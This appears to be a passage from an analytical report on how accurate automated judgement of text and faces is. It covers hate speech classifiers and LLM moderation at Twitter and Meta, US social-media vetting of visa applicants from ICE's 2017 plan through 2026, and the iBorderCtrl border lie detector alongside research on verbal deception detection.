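The hateful tweets that classifiers missed were disproportionately about politics and gender. Tonneau and colleagues link this to gaps in academic datasets, few of which cover political hate, although it made up as much as 66% of all hate in the German sample. Classifiers did better in languages and countries where the groups covered by academic datasets more closely matched the groups that hateful tweets attacked, with a correlation of 0.76. Performance was not significantly related to the number of labelled examples. Collecting more examples of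 the same kinds of hate may therefore help less than covering the neglected kinds, although a correlation across twelve languages and countries is weak evidence of causation.

The same caution applies to the gap between languages. The best classifier averaged 23.1% in the five European languages and 9.3% in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. English, the most researched language, reached only 10.1%. India scored highest at 42.9%, far ahead of the United States at 12.3%. But hateful tweets were more than three times as common in the Indian sample, and both scores are about 25 times what a random ranking would achieve. India's higher score may therefore reflect the larger share of hateful tweets rather than better detection.

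Classifiers did poorly on HateDay mainly for reasons other than its inclusion of political hate, which Twitter's rules did not prohibit and most classifiers had not been trained to detect. In their 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues expanded the sample to 540,000 tweets and had raters apply Twitter's own policy, which protects groups defined by race, religion, gender and so on. Under this policy, only 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average. The best older classifier for each language still had an average precision of between 2% and 31%.

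The labels are less reliable than they look. All three raters agreed on 93.4% of HateDay's tweets, but most tweets are plainly harmless, so this figure is a poor measure of agreement on the rest. Of 423 hateful tweets checked from the larger sample, only 103 had been flagged by all three raters, and 169 had been flagged by just one. The lead author reviewed every tweet that anyone had called hateful, so many of the final labels depend on one person's reading of the policy. Some of the classifiers' apparent errors are probably defensible answers to hard cases.

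### A poor judge but a useful sorter

Large platforms often have software pick out suspicious posts and leave the decision to people. With HateDay's best classifiers, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. For English that means 5.1 million tweets a day. If they read only 1%, they would catch between 20% and 40% in most languages.

The 2026 study reaches a more hopeful conclusion by changing the order in which moderators read. A hateful tweet that nobody sees does little harm, so the researchers simulated a queue that also takes account of attention:

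priority = hate score × log(1 + early engagement)

Early engagement is the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. The logarithm prevents a few viral tweets from filling the queue. In the simulation, three moderators review each tweet, and each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour. At that pace, 1,000 moderators can review about 267,000 tweets in an eight-hour day, or roughly 0.5% of the day's English tweets.

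With the staffing Twitter later reported, such a queue would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of this engagement would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, or some $66 million, in English, and 7.9% in all eight languages. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that persistent hate reflects how platforms allocate resources, not technical limits.

The simulation probably overstates how well the method works. It uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to order the queue and to measure the harm prevented, whereas a real moderator can only prevent harm that happens later. It also assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they see, although the trained raters in the same study agreed only moderately. On the other hand, it allows for three reviewers per tweet, which is generous, and a platform has information that the researchers lacked,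 such as user reports and an account's history. The central finding does not depend on the exact costs. Half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores, so the scores are good enough to decide what a moderator reads first but far too imprecise to decide what to delete.

The study also shows how Twitter's whole moderation system performed, including its private classifiers, private data and human moderators. Five months after the sampled day, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The 20% that had disappeared overstates Twitter's efforts, because it includes tweets that users deleted themselves. After the researchers allowed for differences between accounts and tweets, hateful tweets were hardly more likely to disappear than neutral ones, whereas scams were 29 percentage points more likely to. Explicitly violent tweets were about as likely to disappear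 as other hateful tweets, though there were too few of them to detect a small effect. Twitter changed owners during those months, but the old moderation team stayed for about the first month, when most removals would normally happen. Twitter's last transparency report before the sale had presented hate speech as one of the categories it acted on most. Like Facebook's proactive rate, a count of actions leaves out the posts on which nobody acted.

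### The threat about the dishes

The raters for HateDay judged what a tweet expressed. Many platform rules also refer to what its author intended, which is harder to establish. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025), in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, compared those rules with the research meant to help enforce them. Twitter's policy on hateful organisations covered those that had "systematically and intentionally" promoted hateful conduct. Instagram allows people to share hate speech to challenge it, but asks them to make that intention clear. TikTok's definition covers content that "intends to or does attack" a group, so intent is enough but not required.

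The researchers then reviewed 42 datasets of abusive language. Twenty mentioned intent in their instructions to raters, and 15 gave raters some context, such as the surrounding conversation or account details. Only three did both and also asked whom the post was aimed at. Raters who must judge intent without context have to guess, and the classifier is then trained on their guesses as if they were correct.

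Classifiers used even less information. Of 168 papers on detection methods, 16 used data about the author, the most common kind of context, and two took account of a platform's rules. Most of the papers (99) focused on comparing models on benchmarks.

One of the study's examples is the message "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again." ToxicBERT, a classifier from the Detoxify family, flagged it as toxic and threatening. Nearly any reader would take it for exasperation between people who share a kitchen. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, an LLM from 2022, a set of such statements with and without a description of the situation, and the description affected its answers. Four older classifiers gave inconsistent results and relied heavily on single words.

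The dishes sentence combines two problems. Recognising a figure of speech takes general knowledge of how people talk. LLMs have a great deal of that, and a better model can solve this problem by itself. Judging whether this sender means this threat takes facts about him, such as whether he has hurt the recipient before, and a better model can help only if someone supplies them. But Wang and colleagues point out that more context can intrude on privacy, tire raters, and even reduce agreement between them because they interpret it differently.

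They suggest that platforms could sometimes ask people what they mean before they post. The answers would be evidence but hardly proof, since someone who intends harm can lie. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) shows how easy it is to read too much into such answers. The company offered rule-breakers a short course that would clear a first minor offence, and nearly half of the respondents said they hadn't known the rule. Meta took this as evidence that many people break its rules unintentionally, but someone can intend to insult immigrants without knowing that a rule forbids it.

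### LLMs as moderators

HateDay tested two LLMs, both small even for 2024, and they did worse than older classifiers trained on labelled posts. LLMs have improved greatly since then, and a platform that uses them can change its written policy without collecting new training labels.

The 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues includes the most relevant test, because it used a representative sample of tweets. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025, received a written definition of hate speech and classified tweets one at a time. It found a large share of the hateful tweets, but its precision was so low that a platform that deleted everything it flagged would have deleted mostly permissible speech.

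This is strong evidence against using that model with those instructions to delete tweets automatically, but weaker evidence about LLMs in general. The researchers instructed the model to include "subtle or implicit negativity toward a group", whereas the raters' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence. Some of the model's false alarms may have been correct under the broader definition. The model also had no conversation or account history, and it answered only yes or no, so the researchers could not raise a threshold to make it more selective. Newer models might do considerably better if given the exact policy and the thread, but testing this would require running them on the same kind of random sample.

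Most other recent tests use collections in which hate is common, and they show progress but also large differences between models and languages. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), Anthropic's Claude had higher precision and recall than models based on Llama in both English and French. In Greek, both flagged too much. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) applied constructed tests to languages of Southeast Asia. Most models did well in Vietnamese and Indonesian, but several open models struggled with Tamil and Tagalog. Further training on labelled social media posts raised the precision of all the open models, so they gave fewer false alarms.

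The choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of model, so a company could truthfully advertise very different results for the same classifier. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model correctly classified 93.2% of posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. An old method based on counting words reached 89.7% on the same posts, which suggests the hate was explicit enough to find without much understanding. On another collection, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy was 75.7%, and its macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, was only 0.48.

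Hate is even harder to detect in images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested four models that process both pictures and text on a balanced set of hateful and harmless memes. Results varied widely, and the most precise open model reached a precision of about 0.70. If hateful memes were as rare as hateful tweets in HateDay, fewer than 2% of the memes that model flagged would be hateful.

Two models with different precision and recall on the same posts must disagree about some of them. A platform that replaces one model with another therefore changes which posts it removes, even if its written policy stays the same. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the language, the kind of post and the share of posts that are hateful, so a single score on a balanced benchmark cannot show whether the new model is better.

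### What Meta claims now

Meta is nevertheless moving moderation from people to LLMs. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that LLMs already handle about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that Meta wants them to handle nine in ten requests for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. The company says that in its tests the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Some employees think the change is too fast.

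Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes models that work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and follow slang, code words and cultural nuance, but the results it gives concern problems other than hate speech. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and reports of fake celebrity accounts fell by 80%. These comparisons are more informative than a proactive rate because they set the new system against the one it replaces. If they hold for hate speech, LLMs could be a clear gain over tired people who read abuse all day. The results are impressive, but they cover comparatively well-defined offences and don't show how well the models distinguish an insult from an attack on a group, or a quoted slur from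 a sincere one.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, welcomed the plan with reservations. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues say it could help smaller languages, wrongly accused users, and moderators, who would see less cruelty. They also warn that AI still handles sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, and ask Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

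Since late 2025 Meta has also published its precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram in the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve is a mistake. This is an improvement on the proactive rate, which ignored wrongful removals. But Meta's own reviewers decide what counts as a mistake, and the figure combines removals under all of its rules. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that in early 2025 the company acted on 3.4 million hateful posts on Facebook and removed 366 million pieces of spam. If the precision figure reflects such proportions, most hate speech removals could be mistakes without visibly changing it.

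Precision, like the proactive rate, leaves out everything that stays up. A company can raise it by removing only the clearest cases. Meta cut back its automatic enforcement in January 2025, saying it wanted to make fewer mistakes, and the 3.4 million hateful posts were its lowest figure since 2018. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports an outside count in which hateful comments aimed at American lawmakers rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after the change. Political events may explain part of the rise, but fewer wrongful removals and more hate are what one would expect from a higher threshold.

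Prevalence is still the figure that could reveal such a trade, but Meta is changing how it measures that too. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI would help estimate how much violating content people see. This could allow larger samples in more languages, but it could also hide errors if the model that measures prevalence misses the same content as the model that removes posts. A coded slur that neither model recognises would stay on the platform and count as harmless, and measured prevalence would fall as more people adopted the code. Independent raters with a random sample could detect this, as they did for Twitter in 2022, but platforms have since restricted the data access that made HateDay possible.

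## Screening visa applicants' posts for dangerous intent

When a social network misreads a post, it usually deletes something harmless or leaves an insult online, but a government that misreads a foreigner's post can wrongly refuse a visa or deport someone. In 2017 the US immigration agency also wanted software to predict what a person would do after arriving, which is a harder judgement than any platform needs to make.

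### What the agency asked for

In July 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) invited technology companies to a hotel near Washington to hear about its "Extreme Vetting Initiative", named after a Donald Trump campaign promise. The Intercept's *These Are the Technology Firms Lining Up to Build Trump's "Extreme Vetting" Program* (2017) lists IBM, Deloitte and LexisNexis among the attendees.

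ICE wanted a system that would estimate an applicant's "probability of becoming a positively contributing member of society" and predict whether the applicant intended to commit crimes or terrorist acts in the United States. The system would search blogs, academic websites, social media and nearly anything else online that doesn't require a password, and would keep checking visitors throughout their stay.

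ICE already ran a more limited screening program. *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Presentation* (2017), a set of slides from ICE's investigative arm, Homeland Security Investigations, describes how the program compares visa applications with existing government records and returns a green or red light. Red means that the records hold potentially damaging information, which agents then review. Anyone with access can check whether such a record exists. The new system would go further by "making determinations via automation if the data retrieved is actionable". Even if this means only that software would choose what an agent reads, a probability that someone will contribute to society is still a prediction about that person.

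Homeland Security Investigations told vendors in *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Q&A July 18, 2017* (2017) that the system would handle over 1.5 million records a year and that ICE would supply the search terms and criteria. One vendor mentioned 10,000 cases forwarded for investigation in a question. In the next day's answers, *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Q&A July 19, 2017* (2017), the agency compared the job to the way private companies look for outliers and sources of risk, and conceded that probably no single product would meet all of ICE's needs. The over-claim began with the buyer, which wrote its requirements as if software could compute these traits.

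### A target with no definition and few examples

In November 2017 a group of experts in machine learning and data mining wrote to the acting secretary of homeland security, urging her to reconsider. A parallel letter from civil society groups, published by the Brennan Center, quotes the experts' main objection that "no computational methods can provide reliable or objective assessments" of the traits ICE wanted to measure.

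One reason is that nobody had defined the traits. Civil society groups pointed out in their letter that no American law defines a "positively contributing member of society." ICE had taken the phrase from Trump's first travel ban, and Just Security's *Extreme Vetting by Algorithm* notes that the administration dropped it from later versions. A developer would have had to decide whether it covered a pensioner who lives with her children, or a nurse who sends most of his pay abroad. Raters can't label such cases consistently without a rule, and choosing the rule would be a political decision.

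Crime and terrorism do have legal definitions, but a developer would have had almost no examples of visitors who went on to commit terrorism. The Intercept reports that ICE's counterterrorism unit reviewed over a million leads a year about suspected visa violators and sent about 8,400 cases to field offices. ICE told vendors that its main focus was people who overstay their visas. There are many examples of overstayers, but a model trained on them would learn to predict overstaying rather than terrorism.

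An invented case shows what goes wrong with so few examples. Suppose a developer has the accounts of ten visitors who carried out attacks, and a list of 10,000 traits, such as using a certain word or posting late at night. Half of all visitors have each trait, and none of the traits has anything to do with violence. The number of traits that all ten attackers can be expected to share by pure coincidence is

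10,000 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 10

A rule that flags anyone with all ten shared traits would catch every known attacker. If the traits are independent, it would flag only about one in a thousand other visitors. Despite these apparently excellent results, the rule would be no more likely to flag the next attacker than any other visitor.

Developers normally detect such flukes by testing a model on examples held back from training, but with only ten attackers, there are hardly any to hold back. Even ten new attackers would be too few for a convincing test, because a program that misses a quarter of all attackers would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. The government also never learns what the people it refused would have done, so it can't count its wrongful refusals. Nearly everyone flagged would be harmless, because attackers are so rare among applicants.

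Developers can work around the shortage of examples of attackers, but each method changes what the system measures. A model trained on past referrals would learn to imitate the officers who made them. Outlier detection needs no examples of attackers, but it finds unusual people, and an applicant may count as unusual just for writing in a rare language. A list of search terms finds posts on a topic, but someone who often writes about bombings may support them, report on them or have fled from them. Inkstick warned that a model with few examples might end up relying on country or ethnicity without being designed to. Deleting religion and nationality from the data would not prevent this, because names, languages and holiday greetings reveal both.

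The experts' statement is sweeping, and if applied to every use of software in screening, it would understate what software can do. Some attackers announce their plans, and a program can find an explicit threat without any theory of who is dangerous. Using an LLM with a written definition would also avoid the shortage of training examples, but there would still be too few examples to test it. Human officers have the same problem, because they rarely find out whether they were right. But the experts were right to object to what ICE requested, which was a prediction of undefined or extremely rare outcomes from whatever a person had put online.

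### From software to staff

ICE dropped the machine-learning requirement in the spring of 2018. Techdirt's *ICE Drops Extreme Vetting Software Plan* (2018) quotes a Washington Post report in which an official said the agency had found no "out-of-the-box" software that could deliver the quality of monitoring it wanted. A spokeswoman, quoted in IAPP's *ICE drops machine learning extreme vetting tech request*, said that after consulting industry and other agencies the programme had "shifted from a technology-based contract to a labor contract". Sharma (2019) also mentions widespread outrage, which may well have contributed to the decision. ICE's stated reason, that no suitable product existed, is narrower than the experts' objection because it leaves open whether one could exist.

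In August 2018 General Dynamics won the new contract, valued at $113 million. *ICE Backs Down on "Extreme Vetting" Automated Social Media Scanning*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes a plan for about 180 people to monitor 10,000 flagged visitors, or about 56 each. POGO welcomed the end of automated scanning but objected to the quota. A quota works like a threshold set by the number of staff, so the agency would monitor 10,000 people even if only 100 gave cause for concern. POGO also wanted ICE to abandon the "positively contributing" standard, since it is as undefined for analysts as it would be for software.

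### A greeting read as a threat

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, made a more general case against such screening. CDT's *Mixed Messages* (2018), by Natasha Duarte, Emma Llansó and Anna Loup, draws on research about text classifiers and identifies five limits:

- Classifiers work best on the kind of text they were built for, and may be unreliable elsewhere.
- They are likely to be less accurate for minorities who seldom appear in the training data.
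- They need clear and consistent definitions, which proposals for mining social media tend to lack.
- The accuracy of the tools, and the agreement between the people who label the data, are too low for decisions with serious consequences.
- People can easily evade text filters, and the filters fall far short of human readers.

The comparison with human readers is out of date. LLMs handle slang, irony and foreign languages far better than the classifiers of 2018, and in the study of social media users' emotions they judged most emotions better than human strangers did. But better software doesn't remove the need for a definition. Evasion may be a bigger problem for visas than for content moderation. Applicants who know that an officer will read their accounts can delete posts or open new accounts, so the posts that remain come disproportionately from people who saw no reason to hide them.

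American officials had run into the language problem in earlier trials of social media vetting. The Daily Beast's *Obama Team Did Some Extreme Vetting of Muslims Before Trump* quotes internal documents noting that "Mohammed" has dozens of spellings in English but only one in Arabic, so searching in the applicant's language gives more accurate results. The documents also said that vetting required expertise in regional culture, religion and terrorism.

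An arrest in the occupied West Bank in October 2017 shows what can happen without that expertise. A Palestinian worker posted a photograph of himself on Facebook and wrote "good morning" in Arabic. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, reports that police relied on an automatic translation, took the words to mean "hurt them" and concluded that he was planning an attack. According to Inquirer's *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), police confirmed only that they had mistakenly arrested a man on suspicion of incitement and then released him. The other details come from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, which said the photograph showed him leaning against a bulldozer at the settlement where he worked. Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* quotes Haaretz as also reporting that Facebook's software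 had translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest.

Machine translation has improved greatly since 2017. But in this case police officers, rather than a classifier, judged the man's intent, and they relied on a mistranslation of his words. CDT calls human review of flagged content essential, and the case shows that the reviewer must also be able to read the original.

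### What officials have said since 2025

In March 2025 senior State Department officials told the news site Axios about "Catch and Revoke", a programme to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), it included AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Jackson Lewis' *'Catch and Revoke' Program Takes Off*, a law firm's summary from the following month, says that AI tools flag people for further investigation and that about 300 had lost their visas.

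Detecting whether a post praises Hamas is easier than the task ICE set in 2017, because it requires judging the post rather than predicting what its author will do. Developers can collect examples, and a current LLM could probably classify clear cases correctly. The results then depend largely on how officials define support.

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for green cards and other benefits, announced a vetting centre in December 2025. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS announces new Vetting Center* says that the centre will use AI and other technology, and will re-examine approved applications as well as pending ones. In August 2026, *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (Lewis, 2026) relayed a report that an internal memo had extended the State Department's social media checks to foreign journalists. Prokerala's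 *US defends wider social media visa checks* reports that the department defended its online screening but would not confirm the memo. The memo, which reportedly requires applicants to open their accounts to consular officers, is evidence of wider screening but not of wider use of AI.

None of the numbers in these reports measures accuracy. "Tens of thousands" is the number of social media accounts covered, and 300 is the number of revocations. Dividing one by the other would not give the tools' precision, because neither figure shows how many accounts the tools flagged, how many revocations began with a flag, or how many of the flagged people supported a terrorist group.

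### What the courts have heard

The best evidence about the definition of support comes from a 2025 trial in which university professors challenged the deportation of students and academics for their political views. John Armstrong, a senior official in the State Department's Bureau of Consular Affairs, testified that the department used broad definitions of antisemitism, according to Erie News Now's *State Department official testifies how Stephen Miller was involved in discussions*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the professors, reports in *Official confirms State Department considered statements critical of Israel and US* that Armstrong also admitted that statements critical of Israel or American foreign policy could make someone deportable. According to the same report, he conceded that the memo on Rümeysa Öztürk, a student whose visa the department revoked, highlighted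 her opinion article and a remote connection with a pro-Palestinian student group.

If the definition is that broad, flagging such an article is not an error by the department's standard. A test against officers' own labels would count the flag as correct, and a more capable model would find more of these articles. Critics who attack only the software's errors therefore miss much of the problem.

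The court declared the deportation policy unlawful and set it aside, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The ruling concerns punishing people for their speech, not how well software reads it. The published evidence includes a diplomatic cable on "Catch and Revoke", so anonymous officials are not the only source for the programme's existence. But the reports and memos on individual students mostly document what officials did once they had a name, not whether software supplied it.

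Unions make much larger claims in a separate lawsuit filed in October 2025. They allege that the government uses AI and other automated tools to watch the online expression of every visa holder and noncitizen in the country, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*. EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) calls this "viewpoint-based surveillance". The government asked the court to dismiss the case in March 2026, and the unions filed the supplemented complaint in May. Officials have acknowledged AI-assisted review of tens of thousands of students' accounts, but surveillance of every noncitizen is still an allegation.

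### Does the software only direct attention?

Officials reply that people make the decisions. Joseph Edlow, the director of USCIS, says in Arab News' *Top US immigration official defends rule targeting 'anti-American' views* that the agency treats posts as one factor and won't automatically deny anyone a benefit because of them. He says the agency is looking for support for terrorist ideology, and calls criticism of a government "one of the most American activities".

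Using a classifier to flag accounts for an officer to review is reasonable in principle. Hate speech classifiers that are far too imprecise to delete posts automatically are still useful for deciding which posts a moderator reads first, and an officer who opens a flagged account can see that a post was a joke or a quotation. Without software, officers would have to choose accounts in some other way, such as by tip-offs or hunches, which may be no fairer.

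The defence that an officer reviews the flag works only if the officer judges independently of it, and that takes time. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial evidence reveals concerted effort to deport noncitizens for their political speech* lists the documents on Yunseo Chung, a permanent resident. The Department of Homeland Security dated its analysis 6 March 2025 and its referral letter 7 March, and the memo on her removal went to the secretary of state on 8 March. The institute's *Landmark trial ends with court's ruling to come* reports that officers arrested Mahmoud Khalil, another permanent resident, one day after the referral in his case. These dates are hard to reconcile with a slow second review, though a quick review can be careful and software may have played no part in either case.

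An agency could test the defence fairly cheaply by mixing flagged accounts with randomly chosen unflagged ones and giving them to reviewers who read the applicants' languages and don't know which are which. The share of flagged accounts that reviewers confirmed would be the tools' precision, which the agency could compare across languages and nationalities. The unflagged accounts would show what the tools miss, but the sample has to be large. If reviewers found nothing in 3,000 of them, the true share could still be about 0.1%, or 50 people among 50,000. This would test whether the tools find the kind of post the agency has defined. To claim that they find dangerous people, the agency would also need to know what the flagged and unflagged applicants went on to do.

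The agency would also have to find out whether flags sway its officers. It could give the same files to two groups of officers and hide the flags from one group. If the officers who see the flags decide against many more applicants, the software is influencing decisions as well as directing attention. The rate at which officers overrule the software wouldn't show this, because a low rate could mean either that the flags are accurate or that nobody checks them.

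## Lie detection by machine, at borders and in text

From 2016 to 2019 the European Union gave 4.5 million euros to iBorderCtrl, a research project on faster and stricter checks of travellers from outside the EU. Its best-known part was a lie detector that judged people's honesty by how their faces moved while they spoke. It ignored what they said, whereas software that screens visa applicants' posts at least uses the applicants' words.

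The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* describes the procedure. Before the journey, a traveller logged on to a website, uploaded a picture of a passport and, in front of a webcam, answered questions such as "What is your surname?" from an avatar in a navy blue uniform. The traveller then received a QR code, which a border guard scanned to see a score out of 100 on a tablet. The system rated people as medium or high risk according to how many of their answers it had judged false, and the guard made the final decision.

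The lie detector, called Silent Talker, came from Manchester Metropolitan University. O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, explain how it works. Small neural networks find the head and eyes in each frame of video and record their state, for example whether the left eye is open, half closed or closed. The developers call these tiny movements "micro gestures". The program summarises 38 such measurements over one second of video, and another network turns the summary into a number between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). The score for an answer is the average over its seconds:

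D = (1/n) × Σ dₛ

Here dₛ is the number for second s, and n is the number of seconds in which the program could detect the face and both eyes. An answer counts as truthful if D is −0.05 or lower and as deceptive if D is 0.05 or higher. Answers in between stay unclassified.

The program learns combinations of gestures from examples instead of using a list of telltale signs or a psychologist's theory, because its developers argue that no single gesture reveals a lie. It can work only if liars' faces differ consistently from honest people's, which psychologists dispute. Ray Bull, a professor of criminal investigation, told The Intercept that the project was "not credible". Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, are also critical of the system but point out that a disputed theory need not matter if the system is accurate enough.

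### Thirty-two people and a suitcase

Fortune (2018) repeated a New Scientist report that the system had a success rate of 76%, which the team hoped to raise to 85%. According to The Independent, the test covered 30 people, half of whom were told to lie, and the software identified the liars with about 76% accuracy. The abstract of the developers' paper also mentions 30 people, but the experiment had 32, of whom 17 lied and 15 told the truth. Accuracy was 73.66% for liars and 75.55% for truth-tellers, so the figure closer to 76% is the one for truth-tellers.

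Everyone in the experiment packed a suitcase with clothes and toiletries. The truth-tellers kept their own names, while the liars received a false identity and an invented relative in the EU. A helper also hid a forbidden item in a perfume box in each liar's suitcase, either a test tube with a supposed infectious agent, soap powder as fake drugs, or seeds. Both groups then answered 13 questions from a still picture of the avatar, while a researcher controlled the interview from another screen.

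In the first test, the program reached an accuracy of about 96%, but it had trained on other seconds of the same people's interviews. To correct for this, O'Shea and colleagues held back one liar and one truth-teller, trained the program on the other 30 people, and repeated this with nine randomly chosen pairs. Accuracy fell to about 75%, which they treated as the result for new people.

Even the 75% figure is uncertain. Accuracy for individual participants ranged from 10% to 100%. These figures are apparently the share of each person's answers that the program classified correctly, since a single verdict on a person could only be right or wrong. If each person is judged by the majority of their answers, the program was right about 13 of the 18 people in the nine pairs, wrong about three and undecided about two. With so few people, that result is compatible with a true accuracy rate anywhere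 from about 47% to 90%. The developers had also adjusted the thresholds by hand using data from the same experiment, which may have inflated the result.

The volunteers also had permission to lie and nothing to lose. A real smuggler may be more nervous and easier to detect, but an honest traveller who has fled a war or once had trouble with a border guard may be nervous too. The experiment had no honest participants with much to fear, so the program could not have learned to distinguish fear from deceit.

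O'Shea and colleagues set out to show only that the method could beat chance, called the results promising and asked for more data. That was reasonable, but they also wrote that avatars "will be suitable for detecting deception in border crossing interviews", which a test with a still picture and 32 volunteers cannot support.

### Field trials without an error rate

In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept took the lie-detection test before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system classified four answers as false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian police officer told her that she should have further checks because of the result, though nobody carried them out. She saw the details only after filing a request under European privacy law.

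One traveller's result can't establish an error rate, but hers matches the developers' own figures. If the program accepts 75.55% of honest people's answers, an honest traveller who answers 16 questions can expect about four (16 × 0.2445) to be classed as lies. Mistakes were unevenly spread in the laboratory, where three of the nine honest people had none. The share of honest travellers who get into trouble therefore depends on how many "false" answers the system allows, and the developers' paper gives no error rate for whole interviews.

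In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a civil liberties activist and member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's research agency for its documents on iBorderCtrl. According to *EU*, a statement by the free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19, the agency released one document in full and part of another. It withheld the rest to protect the commercial interests of the companies involved, and Breyer sued. The heading of the EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021) lists the commercial exception and the question of an overriding public interest. The law firm De Bandt reports that the court annulled part of the agency's decision. According to Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, this gave access to the documents' general discussion of the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology, but not to what they said about iBorderCtrl's own reliability, false positives or risk of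 discrimination.

Breyer appealed and lost in September 2023. The EU's Court of Justice held that for a research project it was enough for the public to learn the results. As ARTICLE 19 notes, the court also limited secrecy for future projects. Only the "tools and technologies" developed in a project can be withheld as trade secrets, results are not automatically secret, and the public can request documents while research is under way.

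In reply to Breyer's parliamentary questions, the responsible EU commissioner conceded that the project had not evaluated how many people the system classified as liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about some groups. Access to the project's results would therefore not answer these questions. Part of the reason for the gap may be that at a real border nobody knows who lied, except for the few who are caught. In the laboratory, the researchers knew because they had assigned the lies. A field trial could do the same by placing volunteers with false identities among ordinary travellers.

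In *Parliamentary question* (2020), the European Commission answered that the trials had involved only project staff and that the project had not planned to pilot or deploy a working system. That answer is hard to reconcile with a reporter taking the test on her way into Hungary, or with the project's communication plan, which Breyer quotes. The plan said that "a statutory legal basis will be required" for using the technology at borders, and proposed contacting lawmakers to encourage such reforms.

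### Screening 700 million travellers

Without field results, outsiders can only work from the laboratory figure. The Intercept reports that more than 700 million people enter the EU each year. Suppose one in 1,000 lies about something that matters, and the system is right about 76% of liars and 76% of honest people. Of 700 million travellers, 700,000 would then be liars and 699.3 million would be honest.

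| | At 76% accuracy | At 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Liars flagged | 532,000 | 595,000 |
| Liars missed | 168,000 | 105,000 |
| Honest travellers flagged | 167.8 million | 104.9 million |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.3% | 0.6% |

At 76% accuracy, the system flags about 168 million honest people, and more than 99 in 100 flags are wrong. If each flag led to a five-minute check, guards would spend about 14 million hours a year checking honest people. Reaching the team's target of 85% would spare some 63 million honest travellers, but only one flag in 177 would be correct.

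The percentages would be the same for any number of travellers, so they still apply even though iBorderCtrl was meant only for people from outside the EU. They do depend on the share of liars, which is invented. If one traveller in 100 lied, about 3% of the flags would be correct at 76% accuracy. If one in 1,000 lied, the system would have to flag fewer than one honest traveller in 1,300 for half the flags to be correct. At 76% accuracy, it would flag about one in four.

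A flag raises the chance that a traveller is lying from 0.1% to 0.3%, so a guard choosing 100 people at random to question would do better to choose from the flagged group. But nearly all 100 would still be honest, and 168,000 liars would arrive with scores that marked them as truthful.

### Lies in writing

The Independent reported in 2018 that the researcher Bennett Kleinberg, an early critic of iBorderCtrl, considered the idea controversial and short of evidence. He later co-wrote the largest review of a rival approach, which looks for lies in people's words. That review, *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), collected 289 reports from 25 years of research. It pooled the results of 3,653 models and found an average accuracy of 74.4%, plus or minus about three points, for collections in which half the statements are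 lies.

That figure is almost the same as iBorderCtrl's, but far more evidence supports it. However, on collections where 90% of the statements belonged to one class, the models averaged 83.6%, less than the 90% a program would score by always choosing that class.

Newer methods have helped little. Language models of the generation before LLMs, usually trained further on labelled lies, did 3.5 percentage points better than simple statistical models. LLMs did 1.2 points worse than the simple models, probably because researchers mostly just gave them instructions. Loconte and colleagues see a ceiling of 70% to 75%, partly because methods that rely on trained people reach similar figures. Experts who score a statement for signs such as sensory detail are right about 70% of the time, and interviews designed to make lying harder reach 71%. But the proposed ceiling draws on the average accuracy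 of past models, and future models may exceed it.

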